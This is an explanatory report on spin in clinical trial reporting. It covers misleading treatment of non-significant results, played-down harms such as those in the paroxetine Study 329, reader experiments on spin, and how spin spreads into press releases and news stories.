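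The praise is only partly deserved, because the numbers and the abstract come from different papers. The main report, *Prehospital transdermal glyceryl trinitrate in patients with ultra-acute presumed stroke (RIGHT-2)* (Bath, Scutt and colleagues, 2019), states in its abstract that the researchers "found no difference" and that the drug "does not seem to improve functional outcome". The researchers explain only in the discussion that the interval runs from "a clinically insignificant benefit" to "a clinically significant hazard". The more cautious abstract is from *Prehospital Transdermal Glyceryl Trinitrate for Ultra-Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Bath, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2019), which covers the 145 patients with bleeding in the brain and reports an odds ratio of 1.87 (0.98 to 3.57). Even this abstract first states that the drug "worsened outcomes", which is a little stronger than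 the interval allows.

In the main abstract, "does not seem to improve" is a fair summary for stroke patients. The researchers designed RIGHT-2 to detect an odds ratio of 0.70, and the interval goes no lower than 0.97, so they could rule out the benefit they were looking for, which the ORBITA investigators could not. "No difference" is not a fair summary, because the interval also includes 60% higher odds of a worse outcome. A later trial of the same treatment stopped for safety reasons after 325 patients, although its result was also non-significant.

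### The smallest effect that matters

To avoid both errors, researchers should decide before the trial on the smallest effect that would matter, and afterwards check where the confidence interval lies. If the whole interval is below that threshold, they can say that the treatment has no important benefit. If the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter, the trial is inconclusive. They should set the threshold first because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a threshold just above it.

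Suppose a painkiller must beat a placebo by 10 points on a 100-point scale to be worth taking, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 25. Three trials of different sizes each estimate a benefit of 3 points.

| Patients per group | 95% interval | p-value | Power to detect 10 points | What the researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −6.8 to 12.8 | 0.55 | 52% | Inconclusive |
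| 400 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.09 | Over 99% | No important benefit |
| 900 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.01 | Over 99% | A real benefit, but too small to matter |

The first trial leaves open a worthwhile benefit, and the second rules one out. Authors who went by the p-values would probably report nearly the opposite, with no effect in the first trial and a trend towards benefit in the second. The third trial's result is significant only because the trial was so large.

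To show that two treatments are equally good, researchers need a limit on the difference in both directions, called an equivalence margin, and the whole interval has to fit inside it. If the comparator in the example had been an older painkiller and the margin had been 10 points either way, the second and third trials would show equivalence and the first would not.

A non-inferiority trial aims only to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Researchers use this design when the new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. Only the unfavourable end of the interval matters. Even the smallest trial in the example, whose interval extends to −6.8, would pass with a margin of 10 points, though it would fail with a margin of 5.

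Choosing the threshold is difficult. Hemming and colleagues note that authors rarely state the smallest important effect, and that the target effect they plan a trial around usually reflects what is feasible to detect. ORBITA's 30 seconds is therefore only a stand-in for the smallest important effect. If patients would value an extra 15 seconds, the trial was even further from ruling out a useful benefit.

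Hemming and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods might be easier to interpret because they give the probability of an effect directly. They cite a large trial of blood plasma from recovered Covid patients. The ratio of survival rates was 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07), and a Bayesian reanalysis put the chance of any benefit at 64%. But "any benefit" includes benefits too small to notice, so this method needs a threshold too.

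### When a non-inferiority trial fails

Setting a non-inferiority margin does not prevent spin if authors ignore the result. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 42 such trials. Sixteen failed to establish non-inferiority or were inconclusive, and 11 of those 16 reports contained spin. Eight drew attention to significant results elsewhere, such as in secondary outcomes or subgroups. Six claimed or emphasised non-inferiority anyway, and two presented the failure as evidence of equivalence. Some reports did more than one of these.

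The margins were often hard to assess. Most were between 7 and 25 percentage points, and only 12 of the 42 reports explained how the margin was chosen. That choice can decide whether a trial establishes non-inferiority. In one trial, treatment suppressed the virus in 80% of patients on a new drug combination and 84% on the standard one, and the interval for the difference ran from −10.4 to 1.5 points. Hernandez and colleagues list non-inferiority as not established, but it would have been with a margin of 12 points, the most common in their review.

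Other authors claim comparability without running a non-inferiority trial. Singstock and colleagues describe a myeloma report whose authors saw a "trend favoring" one drug combination and also suggested that the two were comparable, so they made both errors about the same comparison.

### When removing spin creates the opposite error

The rewritten breast cancer abstract no longer overstated the drug's benefit, but its phrase "not more effective" implied that the drug had no benefit, which the data did not establish. Hemming and colleagues list "was no more effective than placebo" among their examples of wording that wrongly implies no difference. A check for spin can therefore miss this error.

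Writing "the trial did not show that treatment A was more effective" instead of "treatment A was not more effective" would fix the problem, because it describes the evidence rather than the treatment. It is better still to say what remains possible. Hemming and colleagues suggest adding that the findings "do not rule out a positive effect". However, editors and reviewers sometimes insist on phrases such as "not significant" to prevent spin.

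### Who gains from each error

Calling a non-significant result a "trend" keeps a failed treatment looking promising, which helps the drug's sponsor and academics who want to publish or raise money for a larger trial. Claiming "no effect" is more useful to people who need to show that a danger is absent, such as a drug company reporting on side effects or an AI developer testing whether its model helps people create biological threats, as OpenAI did in 2024. It also helps critics of a treatment. The president of the Lown Institute responded to ORBITA by talking about the money spent on "unnecessary stents". A sponsor can benefit from the same error if a non-inferiority trial fails and the authors call the drugs equivalent.

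A company that wants to prove a benefit has reason to pay for a large trial, since a small one will probably fail. But if it wants to report no harm, and readers accept a non-significant result as proof, a small trial serves it better. If the 10-point difference in the painkiller example were a harm, a trial with 20 people per group would miss it about three times in four. Requiring the company to show that the whole interval lay below the smallest harm that matters would give it a reason to pay for a bigger trial, because one that small would usually fail even if the drug were harmless.

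## How do trial reports play down harms?

A trial that is large enough to test whether a drug works can be far too small to test whether it is dangerous. A trial of the painkiller that had to beat a placebo by 10 points on a 100-point scale would need about 100 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit. If the drug also doubled the rate of a dangerous reaction from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 patients per group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. Researchers rarely recruit that many because they set a trial's size by its primary outcome, which is usually a benefit. Trials are also often short, as Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) point out in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, and often exclude people with other illnesses.

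Harms also come in many kinds, and researchers seldom specify them in advance. A careful reader can detect a buried failed primary outcome by checking what the authors planned to measure. But if nobody specified a harm, authors can decide after seeing the data how to define it, what to group it with and whether to mention it. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reviewed 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that only 14 fully defined their planned outcomes for both benefits and harms. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found that 3 of 8 trials did so.

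### What zero events can show

Sometimes a report says that no patient suffered a particular harm. That sounds conclusive, but its value depends on how many patients took the drug. If the true rate of the harm is *p*, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the data is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

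If 300 patients take a drug and none has a heart attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, because at that rate a trial of 300 would have no heart attacks about 5% of the time. With 30 patients the limit is roughly 1 in 10, and with 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

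In the 3/*n* limit, *n* includes only patients who received the treatment. A report of "no serious adverse events" in a trial of 60 people, half of them on placebo, therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 10. The limit also assumes that the researchers noticed every case. If they noticed only half, it doubles to 6/*n*.

### Leaving harms out of the abstract

The simplest way to play down a harm is to leave it out. Lazarus and colleagues examined 128 abstracts of studies without random assignment and found that 34 (27%) failed to report adverse events or gave harms too little attention. An adverse event is any unwanted medical event during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. The robotic physiotherapy abstracts were far worse at reporting harms.

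Vera-Badillo and colleagues (2013), in *Bias in reporting of end points of efficacy and toxicity*, examined 164 late-stage trials of breast cancer treatments. They judged the reporting of toxicity to be biased in 67% of the trials and the reporting of the primary outcome to be biased in 33%. Only 32% of the abstracts gave the frequency of grade 3 and 4 toxicity, meaning severe or life-threatening harm.

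"Biased" may be too strong a word for some of these articles. *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* describes a published scale that rates toxicity reporting from 1 (excellent) to 7 (very poor) and counts scores of 5 or more as biased. The score depends on whether toxicity appears in the abstract, discussion, conclusion or results table. It therefore measures how prominently harms are reported, so an article with accurate figures in a table could still score badly.

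Vera-Badillo and colleagues also found that trials with a significant primary outcome were more likely to under-report toxicity. Spin about benefits, by contrast, is most common in failed trials. A likely reason is that researchers with a successful trial don't want a list of harms to detract from the result. Counts that cover only failed trials therefore probably miss many of the reports that play down harms. According to PharmaTimes' *Canadian analysis finds spin and bias in many published breast cancer studies*, funding did not explain the bias, which did not differ between industry and academic trials.

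Some journal articles even leave out deaths. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) cites a comparison of journal articles with fuller trial summaries for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides.

### Declaring a treatment safe

A non-significant difference in harms does not show that a treatment is safe, just as a non-significant difference in benefits does not show that it is ineffective. The uncertainty is usually greater for harms because the trial was not designed to detect differences in them. Yet Lazarus and colleagues found that 15 of 128 abstracts (11.8%) declared a treatment safe on this basis. Authors who select results tend to prefer significant ones for benefits and non-significant ones for harms, and Lazarus and colleagues count both as selective reporting.

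Lazarus and colleagues cite a study of 54 patients with prolonged seizures, which reported that valproate worked as well as phenytoin, "with no significant cardiovascular compromise". They object that 30% of one group died, compared with 11% of the other. But the higher death rate was in the phenytoin group, so it is little evidence that the study hid a danger of valproate. The small sample is a better objection. If half the patients received valproate, finding no heart problems among them would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 9.

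### Reassuring words

Authors can also report harms and then reassure readers about them. The usual phrase is "well tolerated", and cancer researchers often write that toxicity was "manageable". Neither term has a fixed definition. "Manageable" describes what doctors can do about a harm, and a patient may still find severe nausea intolerable after months of managing it.

These words can be accurate. Lazarus and colleagues criticise the use of "well tolerated" in an abstract about esomeprazole, a stomach drug, because 22 patients (16%) had adverse events that may have been due to the drug. Most of those events were mild and brief, so the description may have been fair. But a reader of the abstract cannot tell this case from the medication switch in which 13 of 116 patients stopped treatment, because the same phrase was used for both. The number of patients who stopped because of adverse events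 would be more useful and take no more space.

Junqueira and colleagues advise authors to avoid "safe" and "safety". Readers may take "safe" to mean that a treatment does no harm, when the author means only that its benefits seemed to outweigh its harms. The patient representatives they consulted felt that "side effect" plays harms down.

### Study 329

The best-documented case of played-down harms is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, funded it. Researchers at 12 centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded, as quoted in The BMJ, that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in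 adolescents".

Le Noury and colleagues later reanalysed the trial from the company's records, following the original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points, whereas the protocol treated a 4-point difference as meaningful. The three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). The only significant benefits in the 2001 paper were on four measures that were not in the protocol.

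The company's report, the 2001 paper and the reanalysis all give different numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

*The reanalysis figures for imipramine and placebo each include one possible case.*

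Part of the increase comes from how the events were labelled. The patients' doctors had recorded suicidal thoughts and acts, but the company's coders mostly filed them under "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues used the doctors' words instead. They also counted events while patients were tapering off the drug after the eight weeks, so the 11 covers a longer period than the 5. They acknowledge that other reasonable decisions, especially about three borderline patients, would change the totals.

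Keller and colleagues listed only adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients. In a group of 93, this rule excludes any event that affected four or fewer people. It can also hide a common problem if coders record it under several labels. Agitation, for example, could appear as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis (excessive movement) or emotional lability. A problem that affected more than 10% of patients could then be missing from the table because no single label exceeded 5%.

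Grouping different kinds of events together also made the difference between paroxetine and placebo look smaller. The 2001 paper put psychiatric events in a "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every treatment group. The category held 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than two to one. Without headaches and dizziness, 61 remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or about four to one.

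A third way to play down harms was to ask doctors whether the drug had caused them. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but the paper reported that the treating doctor attributed only one of the 11 to paroxetine. In a randomized trial, the comparison between groups makes such opinions largely unnecessary. The doctors' opinions were also unreliable. One doctor who knew that a patient was on placebo called a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment had failed to help.

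Poor record-keeping had less effect on the comparison between paroxetine and placebo. Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms for 93 patients and found that the company's listings had missed 14% of adverse events on paroxetine and 13% on placebo. Missing similar shares of events in both groups would lower both totals without hiding much of the difference between them.

### The original authors' reply

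Healy (2015), a member of the reanalysis team, published a letter in *Study 329* from nine of the original authors. They called the word "misreported" pejorative and wrong. They said they had added the extra measures of depression before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, and denied that a ghostwriter had written the paper. They also made two main arguments about harms.

The first defence was that the reanalysis used a coding dictionary, MedDRA, that was not available when the researchers did the study. This is fair but limited. The researchers used the system they had, but they did not need a newer dictionary to see that "emotional lability" was a poor description of a suicide attempt, and the doctors' own words were in the records.

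The original authors' second, better argument was that Le Noury and colleagues had required statistical significance for benefits but run no statistical tests on harms, leaving readers to judge the raw counts. They pointed out that confidence intervals were available. Healy answered that no randomized trial is designed to detect harms adequately, so a non-significant result cannot show that harms are absent. This is a good reason to report harms that are not statistically significant, but it doesn't justify leaving out confidence intervals.

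Confidence intervals would have helped the reanalysts' case. On the 2001 counts, paroxetine was associated with about 4 extra patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour per 100, with a 95% interval from 2 fewer to 11 more. The difference is not significant (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test), but the interval includes a very serious harm. On the 2015 counts, the estimate is about 10 extra per 100, with an interval from 2 to 18 and a p-value of 0.02. So even the lower 2001 counts did not support reassurance about suicide risk, and whether the difference is significant depends on how people coded and counted a few patients.

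The original authors later accused the reanalysts, in a formal reply to the BMJ, of bias and of coding harms while knowing who had taken which drug. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues answered in *Study 329* that neither coder had known. The original authors also cited another analysis that found no significant difference in suicidality. Jureidini and colleagues replied that it relied on the 2001 paper, so it could not confirm that paper's counts.

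Le Noury and colleagues disclose competing interests of their own. Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyze Study 329. The team also examined only a third of the patients' original forms. Their strongest protection against bias is publishing their coding and data, so others can check each decision.

In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading journal article. The journal did not add a notice alerting readers to concerns about the article until September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking the article's retraction because the plaintiff lacked standing, according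 to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal had not finished its own review by then.

### What CONSORT Harms 2022 asks for

For years, the main CONSORT checklist had only one item on harms. The CONSORT group added a separate harms checklist in 2004. Across 13 reviews covering 522 trials, Junqueira and colleagues found that the share of trials meeting each item on the harms checklist ranged from 9% to 69%. Trials published after 2004 did only slightly better than earlier ones.

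The 2022 version puts harms into the main checklist, with 13 revised items and 3 new ones. It asks authors to:

- summarise the results for both benefits and harms in the abstract;
- define the harms they planned to measure, and say how and when they measured them;
- explain how they found any other harms and what rule they used to select which to report;
- say whether the people assessing harms knew which treatment each patient had received;
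- give the number of patients analysed for harms and the dates of follow-up.

Several of these would have made Study 329 easier to read critically. Keller and colleagues would have had to state their 5% threshold as a selection rule and say whether they had counted the tapering period. Junqueira and colleagues also want authors to say whether they looked for harms systematically, for instance by giving every patient the same questionnaire, or waited for patients to mention them. Researchers who wait usually find fewer harms, so a low count may be due to how little they asked.

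The checklist does less to limit how abstracts interpret harms. An abstract could give full counts of adverse events, satisfy the item on harms and still call the drug well tolerated.

Many trials fall well short of the 2022 standard. Only 10 of the 58 nose surgery trials adequately summarised both benefits and harms in the abstract. Seven of the eight MDMA trials did so, but none met more than 64% of the recommendations overall, though most were published before the standard existed. Junqueira and colleagues intended the 2022 standard to serve until CONSORT itself was updated, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published that update in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The update is too recent for these reviews to show whether it has improved the reporting of harms.

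## Does spin change what readers believe?

A misleading abstract does little harm if readers recognize the spin and discount it. To test whether they do, researchers have randomly assigned readers to read an account of a study either with or without spin, then asked them how well they thought the treatment worked.

### Experienced researchers reading whole abstracts

The first of these experiments was SPIIN, the 2014 trial for which Boutron and colleagues rewrote the fulvestrant abstract and 29 others. They recruited 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed French grant applications, and each clinician read one abstract. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the main question was how likely it was that "treatment A would be beneficial to patients", from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average answer was 3.6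 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If someone picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the spun abstract would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin made no difference. Both groups were sceptical, with average ratings well below the midpoint.

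Readers of the abstracts with spin rated the trials as less rigorous than other readers did (4.5 against 5.1), so they may have sensed that something was wrong. They still viewed the treatment more favorably, and they were more interested in reading the full article. Reading it might correct their view of the treatment, though full articles often contain spin too.

A newer experiment, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026), used much the same design with 190 clinicians and researchers and ten abstracts about behavioural treatments for depression. Readers rated the treatment 0.53 points higher with spin (−0.01 to 1.07). The paper concludes that spin "did not convincingly impact" their view, but the results don't rule out an effect. The interval includes SPIIN's 0.71, and the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.8, where 1 would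 be a tie. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.6 points (0.2 to 1.0), which is better evidence for a small effect than either experiment provides alone.

Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, describe a similar trial with physiotherapists. Most of those who read the spun version failed to spot the spin. Readers of the spun version also had more confidence in the treatment than readers of the rewritten one, though the researchers judged the difference "only moderate". The trial used a single abstract, so the result may depend on peculiarities of that text.

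### When only the conclusion is spun

SPIIN could not show which part of an abstract misleads readers, because the two versions of each abstract differed in both their reported results and their conclusions. Shinohara (2017) therefore changed only the conclusion. The team took five published abstracts with overstated conclusions and made sure that both versions of each identified the primary outcome and gave its result. They randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to one version or the other and analysed the answers of 567.

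Physicians rated the benefit 4.10 on average with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 without it. The difference was −0.07 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.28. Shinohara writes that overstatement did not influence the physicians.

This claim of no effect is fairly well supported when judged like any other. The team planned the trial to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 0.56 points on this scale, and the interval excludes any increase above 0.28 points. The result therefore rules out the effect they were looking for, but not an increase of 0.2 points.

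But the spin was often mild. One of the "overstated" conclusions cited "strong evidence" that an exercise programme does not relieve hot flushes, then added that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. Readers of that sentence learned that the treatment had failed on its primary outcome. Another conclusion was that a treatment for depression had improved some measures of functioning at work "but not symptom-based outcomes". A null result with these abstracts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of conclusions that hide the failure completely.

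The physicians noticed the overstatement, rating the overstated conclusions almost a point less valid (3.88 against 4.84). More than 60% of each group said they had relied mainly on the results section, and about 15% on the conclusion. They may read less carefully when they aren't asked to rate an abstract, since 42% said they normally read the conclusion first.

### Titles and promotional words

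Other experiments have tested smaller changes in wording. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016) compared a title that stated the result, "Anticox reduces pain in Green's syndrome", with one that only described the study. Both the drug and the disease were fictitious. The 144 readers were doctors and students attending lectures on how to evaluate evidence, and they marked their confidence in the drug on a 100-millimetre line. Confidence was 2.4 millimetres lower with the title that stated the result (−8.5 to 3.6), after adjustment for each reader's rating of an earlier abstract.

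The interval makes the increase that many journal editors fear unlikely. But the invented trial had found a significant benefit, and the abstract's conclusion used almost the same words as the title. The experiment therefore tested an accurate title, and it can't show what happens when a title claims a benefit that the trial didn't find.

Millar and Budgell (2023), in *Impact of hype on clinicians’ evaluation of trials*, added phrases such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence" to abstracts about spinal care. Twelve chiropractors rated how likely they were to use the findings, averaging 6.29 with the added phrases and 6.67 without. Millar and Budgell rightly said that a pilot this small doesn't indicate what a larger study would find.

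Millar and Budgell were less careful in a later paper, *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*. They wrote that an underpowered pilot had "suggested that hype may bias clinicians' perceptions", citing their own 2023 study, which found no significant differences. The larger experiment had tested 36 students by January 2025 and again found no significant difference. Its abstract estimates the difference at 0.067 points on a 10-point scale but gives no confidence interval, so it does not establish that promotional words are harmless.

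### The same result at p = 0.04 and p = 0.06

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, wrote four versions of an abstract for an invented trial of two back pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, patients on Naranex improved by 1.31 points more than those on Bulofil on a 24-point disability scale. Two versions gave a p-value of 0.04 and a confidence interval that just excluded zero, and the other two gave a p-value of 0.06 and an interval that just included it. One version in each pair also had spin, including a claim in the title that Naranex was better, favourable subgroup results and phrases such as "much better".

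The team randomly assigned 404 volunteers and analysed responses from the 297 who completed the questionnaire, 81% of whom were students. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

Spin greatly changed readers' ratings when the result was non-significant, but not when it was significant. In the significant case, most readers of the plain version already chose 6 or 7, so spin could hardly have raised their ratings.

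The answers without spin are as worrying as the ones with it, because spin seems to have moved readers from underrating the evidence to overrating it. A p-value of 0.06 is weak evidence that Naranex is better, so a sensible answer would be near the neutral 4. Without spin, the typical reader chose the strongest disagreement available, but chose the strongest agreement for almost identical data with a p-value of 0.04. Some readers may have meant only that the trial had not proved Naranex better. But the plain abstract stated in both its results and its conclusion that there was no statistically significant difference, which probably encouraged readers to conclude that the drugs were equally good.

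In the other experiments, too, the gap between two groups shows how far the wording moved readers but not which group was closer to the truth. Shinohara's team, for example, rewrote conclusions to say that a treatment "was not more effective", which overcorrects in the same way as the rewritten fulvestrant abstract.

### Patients and carers reading news stories

The effects were much larger in Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. The team recruited members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers, and used 30 news stories with spin about drug studies that had attracted wide attention. Ten stories covered animal or laboratory studies, ten early trials without random assignment, and ten randomized trials. Each of the three experiments had 300 participants. Each person read one story, with or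 without spin, and rated the probability that the treatment would benefit patients.

Ratings were higher with spin than without it for the animal and laboratory studies (7.5 against 5.8), the early trials (7.6 against 5.8) and the randomized trials (7.2 against 4.9). A randomly chosen reader of a story with spin would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a story without it roughly 70% of the time.

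Spin may not account for all of this, because the researchers also added cautions to the versions without spin. The standard caution for an animal study was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients, which nearly gave readers the answer before they estimated the probability of benefit. Separating the two effects would have required a third version with both the spin and the caution. Readers of the cautioned animal stories still gave an average of 5.8 out of 10, so many of them either discounted the warning or did not treat the scale as a probability.

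The stories also had more spin than average by design, because the researchers chose the one with the most spin when several outlets had covered the same study.

The team emailed 80,763 members. Of these, 1,124 logged on and 900 completed the task, about 1% of those invited. The participants were mostly women over 50 and may not react as other readers would. Another 224 people dropped out after the system had assigned them a story, and the researchers replaced them. If more people dropped out from one version than the other, the groups would no longer be fully comparable, but the dropout would have to be very uneven to produce differences of around two points.

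### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Readers | What differed | Effect on rated benefit, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIIN | 300 clinicians with research experience | Whole abstract | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* | 190 clinicians and researchers | Whole abstract | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.07) |
| Shinohara | 567 primary care physicians | Conclusion only | −0.07 (−0.42 to 0.28) |
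| Wager and colleagues | 144 doctors and students | Title only, and accurate | −0.24 (−0.85 to 0.36) |
| Boutron and colleagues, animal and laboratory studies | 300 patients and carers | Whole story, plus cautions | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Same, early trials | 300 patients and carers | Whole story, plus cautions | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Same, randomized trials | 300 patients and carers | Whole story, plus cautions | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

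*Positive numbers mean that readers rated the treatment higher with spin or, for Wager and colleagues, with the title that stated the result.*

The clearest pattern is that effects are larger when more of the text differs. The true gap between the effects in SPIIN and Shinohara's trial could be small, even though the trials seem to contradict each other. Their estimates differ by 0.78 points, with an interval from about 0.05 to 1.5. Shinohara describes the trials as more complementary than contradictory, which seems right.

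Shinohara's explanation is that readers can correct for an overstated conclusion if they can see the primary result. Some of the spun abstracts in SPIIN did not identify the primary outcome or reported it incompletely, so their readers had less information with which to correct for the spin. But Jankowski and colleagues showed the primary result in every version, with its interval and p-value, and spin still changed readers' answers substantially.

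The wording around the number may explain this. The abstract that Shinohara prints as an example says in its results section that the groups were "not significantly different". Readers of the spun Naranex abstract had to work that out from a p-value of 0.06, next to a sentence saying that Naranex had improved disability. Readers may need a plain statement that the primary outcome was non-significant, as well as the figures. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied that statement on its own.

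Spin affected the patients in the news experiments most, perhaps because they had less expertise or because they read different texts, with more spin and fewer numbers. Boutron and colleagues mention both explanations, and no experiment here gave patients and doctors the same text. Among health professionals, the evidence that expertise protects readers is poor. The readers in SPIIN had more research experience than Shinohara's physicians, yet spin affected them more. In the Naranex experiment, the 57 professionals answered much as the 240 students did.

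The physicians in Shinohara's study, however, may have been unusually good readers. Only 11% of those invited visited the study's website, and 65% of the participants had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine. For the 43 participants who learned about new trials only from drug companies, the interval ran from about −1.5 to 1.4 points, too wide to tell whether they were easier to mislead.

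### From ratings to decisions

Rating a treatment on a screen is different from prescribing it. An increase of 0.6 points would change the decision only if the doctor was already close to prescribing the treatment, and doctors usually have other information, such as guidelines and colleagues' advice.

Some experiments asked about hypothetical decisions. Jankowski and colleagues asked readers whether they would take either drug or fund more trials of it, and the answers broadly followed the main result. Patients who read spun news stories were also more inclined to say that doctors should offer the treatment soon. These answers had no consequences for the participants, and the news researchers acknowledge that they could not find out whether anyone would behave differently.

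There is very little evidence on real decisions. A 2017 review by Chiu and colleagues covered 35 studies, only one of which looked at decision-making. That study compared journal articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Three of the 16 trials without positive results had spin in the published article, and the FDA had judged those trials questionable or negative. This shows that a regulator with its own access to the data can reach a different conclusion from the article, but not what doctors did after reading it.

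Two episodes suggest that reports of research can change what patients take. After critical news coverage of statins, patients in Britain became more likely to stop taking them. Researchers estimated that this could lead to 2,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, although others dispute that interpretation. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, began taking lithium after a report based on animals and a small early study, but later research found that it did not work. Neither episode provides a comparison between spun and accurate coverage of the same findings, so people might have acted the same way after careful reports. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to read spun or plain summaries of new trials and count their prescriptions.

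## How does spin pass into press releases, news stories and lay summaries?

Most patients never see a trial's abstract. They hear about the trial from a news story, which may be based on a press release, or from a short summary written for the public. Writers can add or remove spin in each of these documents, but in the trials that researchers have followed from one document to the next, they rarely removed it.

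### From abstract to press release

For *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues searched four months of science press releases from 2009 and 2010 on EurekAlert!, a free online database. They kept the 70 releases that each covered one published trial with two groups of patients. Two raters looked for spin in every release and in the conclusion of the matching abstract.

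They found spin in 33 releases (47%) and 28 abstract conclusions (40%), mostly for the same trials. The release had spin in 26 of the 28 cases (93%) where the abstract's conclusion did, but in only 7 of the 42 (17%) where it did not. Spin in the release was therefore 5.6 times as common when the abstract's conclusion had it (confidence interval 2.8 to 11.0).

No other factor they examined was as good a predictor of spin. Press officers wrote 40 of the releases, and 48% of these had spin, compared with 47% of the rest. Company funding made no clear difference either (45% against 49%). Releases about small trials had spin twice as often as releases about larger ones, but trial size was no longer a predictor once the team accounted for spin in the abstract.

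The types of spin were also familiar: 13 releases did not acknowledge that the primary outcome was non-significant, 11 stressed improvement within one group, and 7 wrongly claimed that two treatments were equivalent.

Press releases about failed trials in this sample had spin no more often than the others (46% against 48%), whereas in research on abstracts a failed primary outcome is the best predictor of spin. The sample included only 24 failed trials, though, so the true gap could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

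The ratings were somewhat unreliable. Agreement between raters (kappa) averaged 0.56, lower than in most counts of spin in abstracts. The paper also doesn't describe hiding the abstract from the people who rated the press release, so a rater who had just found spin in the abstract may have been quicker to see it in the release. That could inflate the link between the two, though probably not enough to explain the gap between 93% and 17%.

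Journalists who had only the press release could rarely check its claims. Of the 70 releases, 17 gave the size of the effect on the primary outcome, and 29 described the result only in words. Ten mentioned the study's limitations. Twenty-four mentioned harms, but only 14 (20% of all releases) gave numbers for them.

Yavchitz and colleagues also had separate pairs of assessors read either the full article or the press release and judge whether patients should get the treatment. Article readers considered 38 treatments beneficial, 18 neutral and 14 not beneficial. Press release readers considered 55 beneficial and 2 neutral. They overestimated the benefit for 16 of the 33 releases with spin and 3 of the 37 without it. Unlike the experiments on abstracts and news stories, this study did not assign spin at random, so weak trials may account for some of the difference.

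### From press release to news story

For 41 of the trials, Yavchitz and colleagues found at least one news story and examined the one with the most words about the study. Spin appeared in 17 abstracts, 19 press releases and 21 news stories. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 had a press release and a news story with the same spin. Another three press releases had spin although the abstract's conclusion had none, and journalists repeated the spin. Only two of the 21 news stories with spin followed a press release without it.

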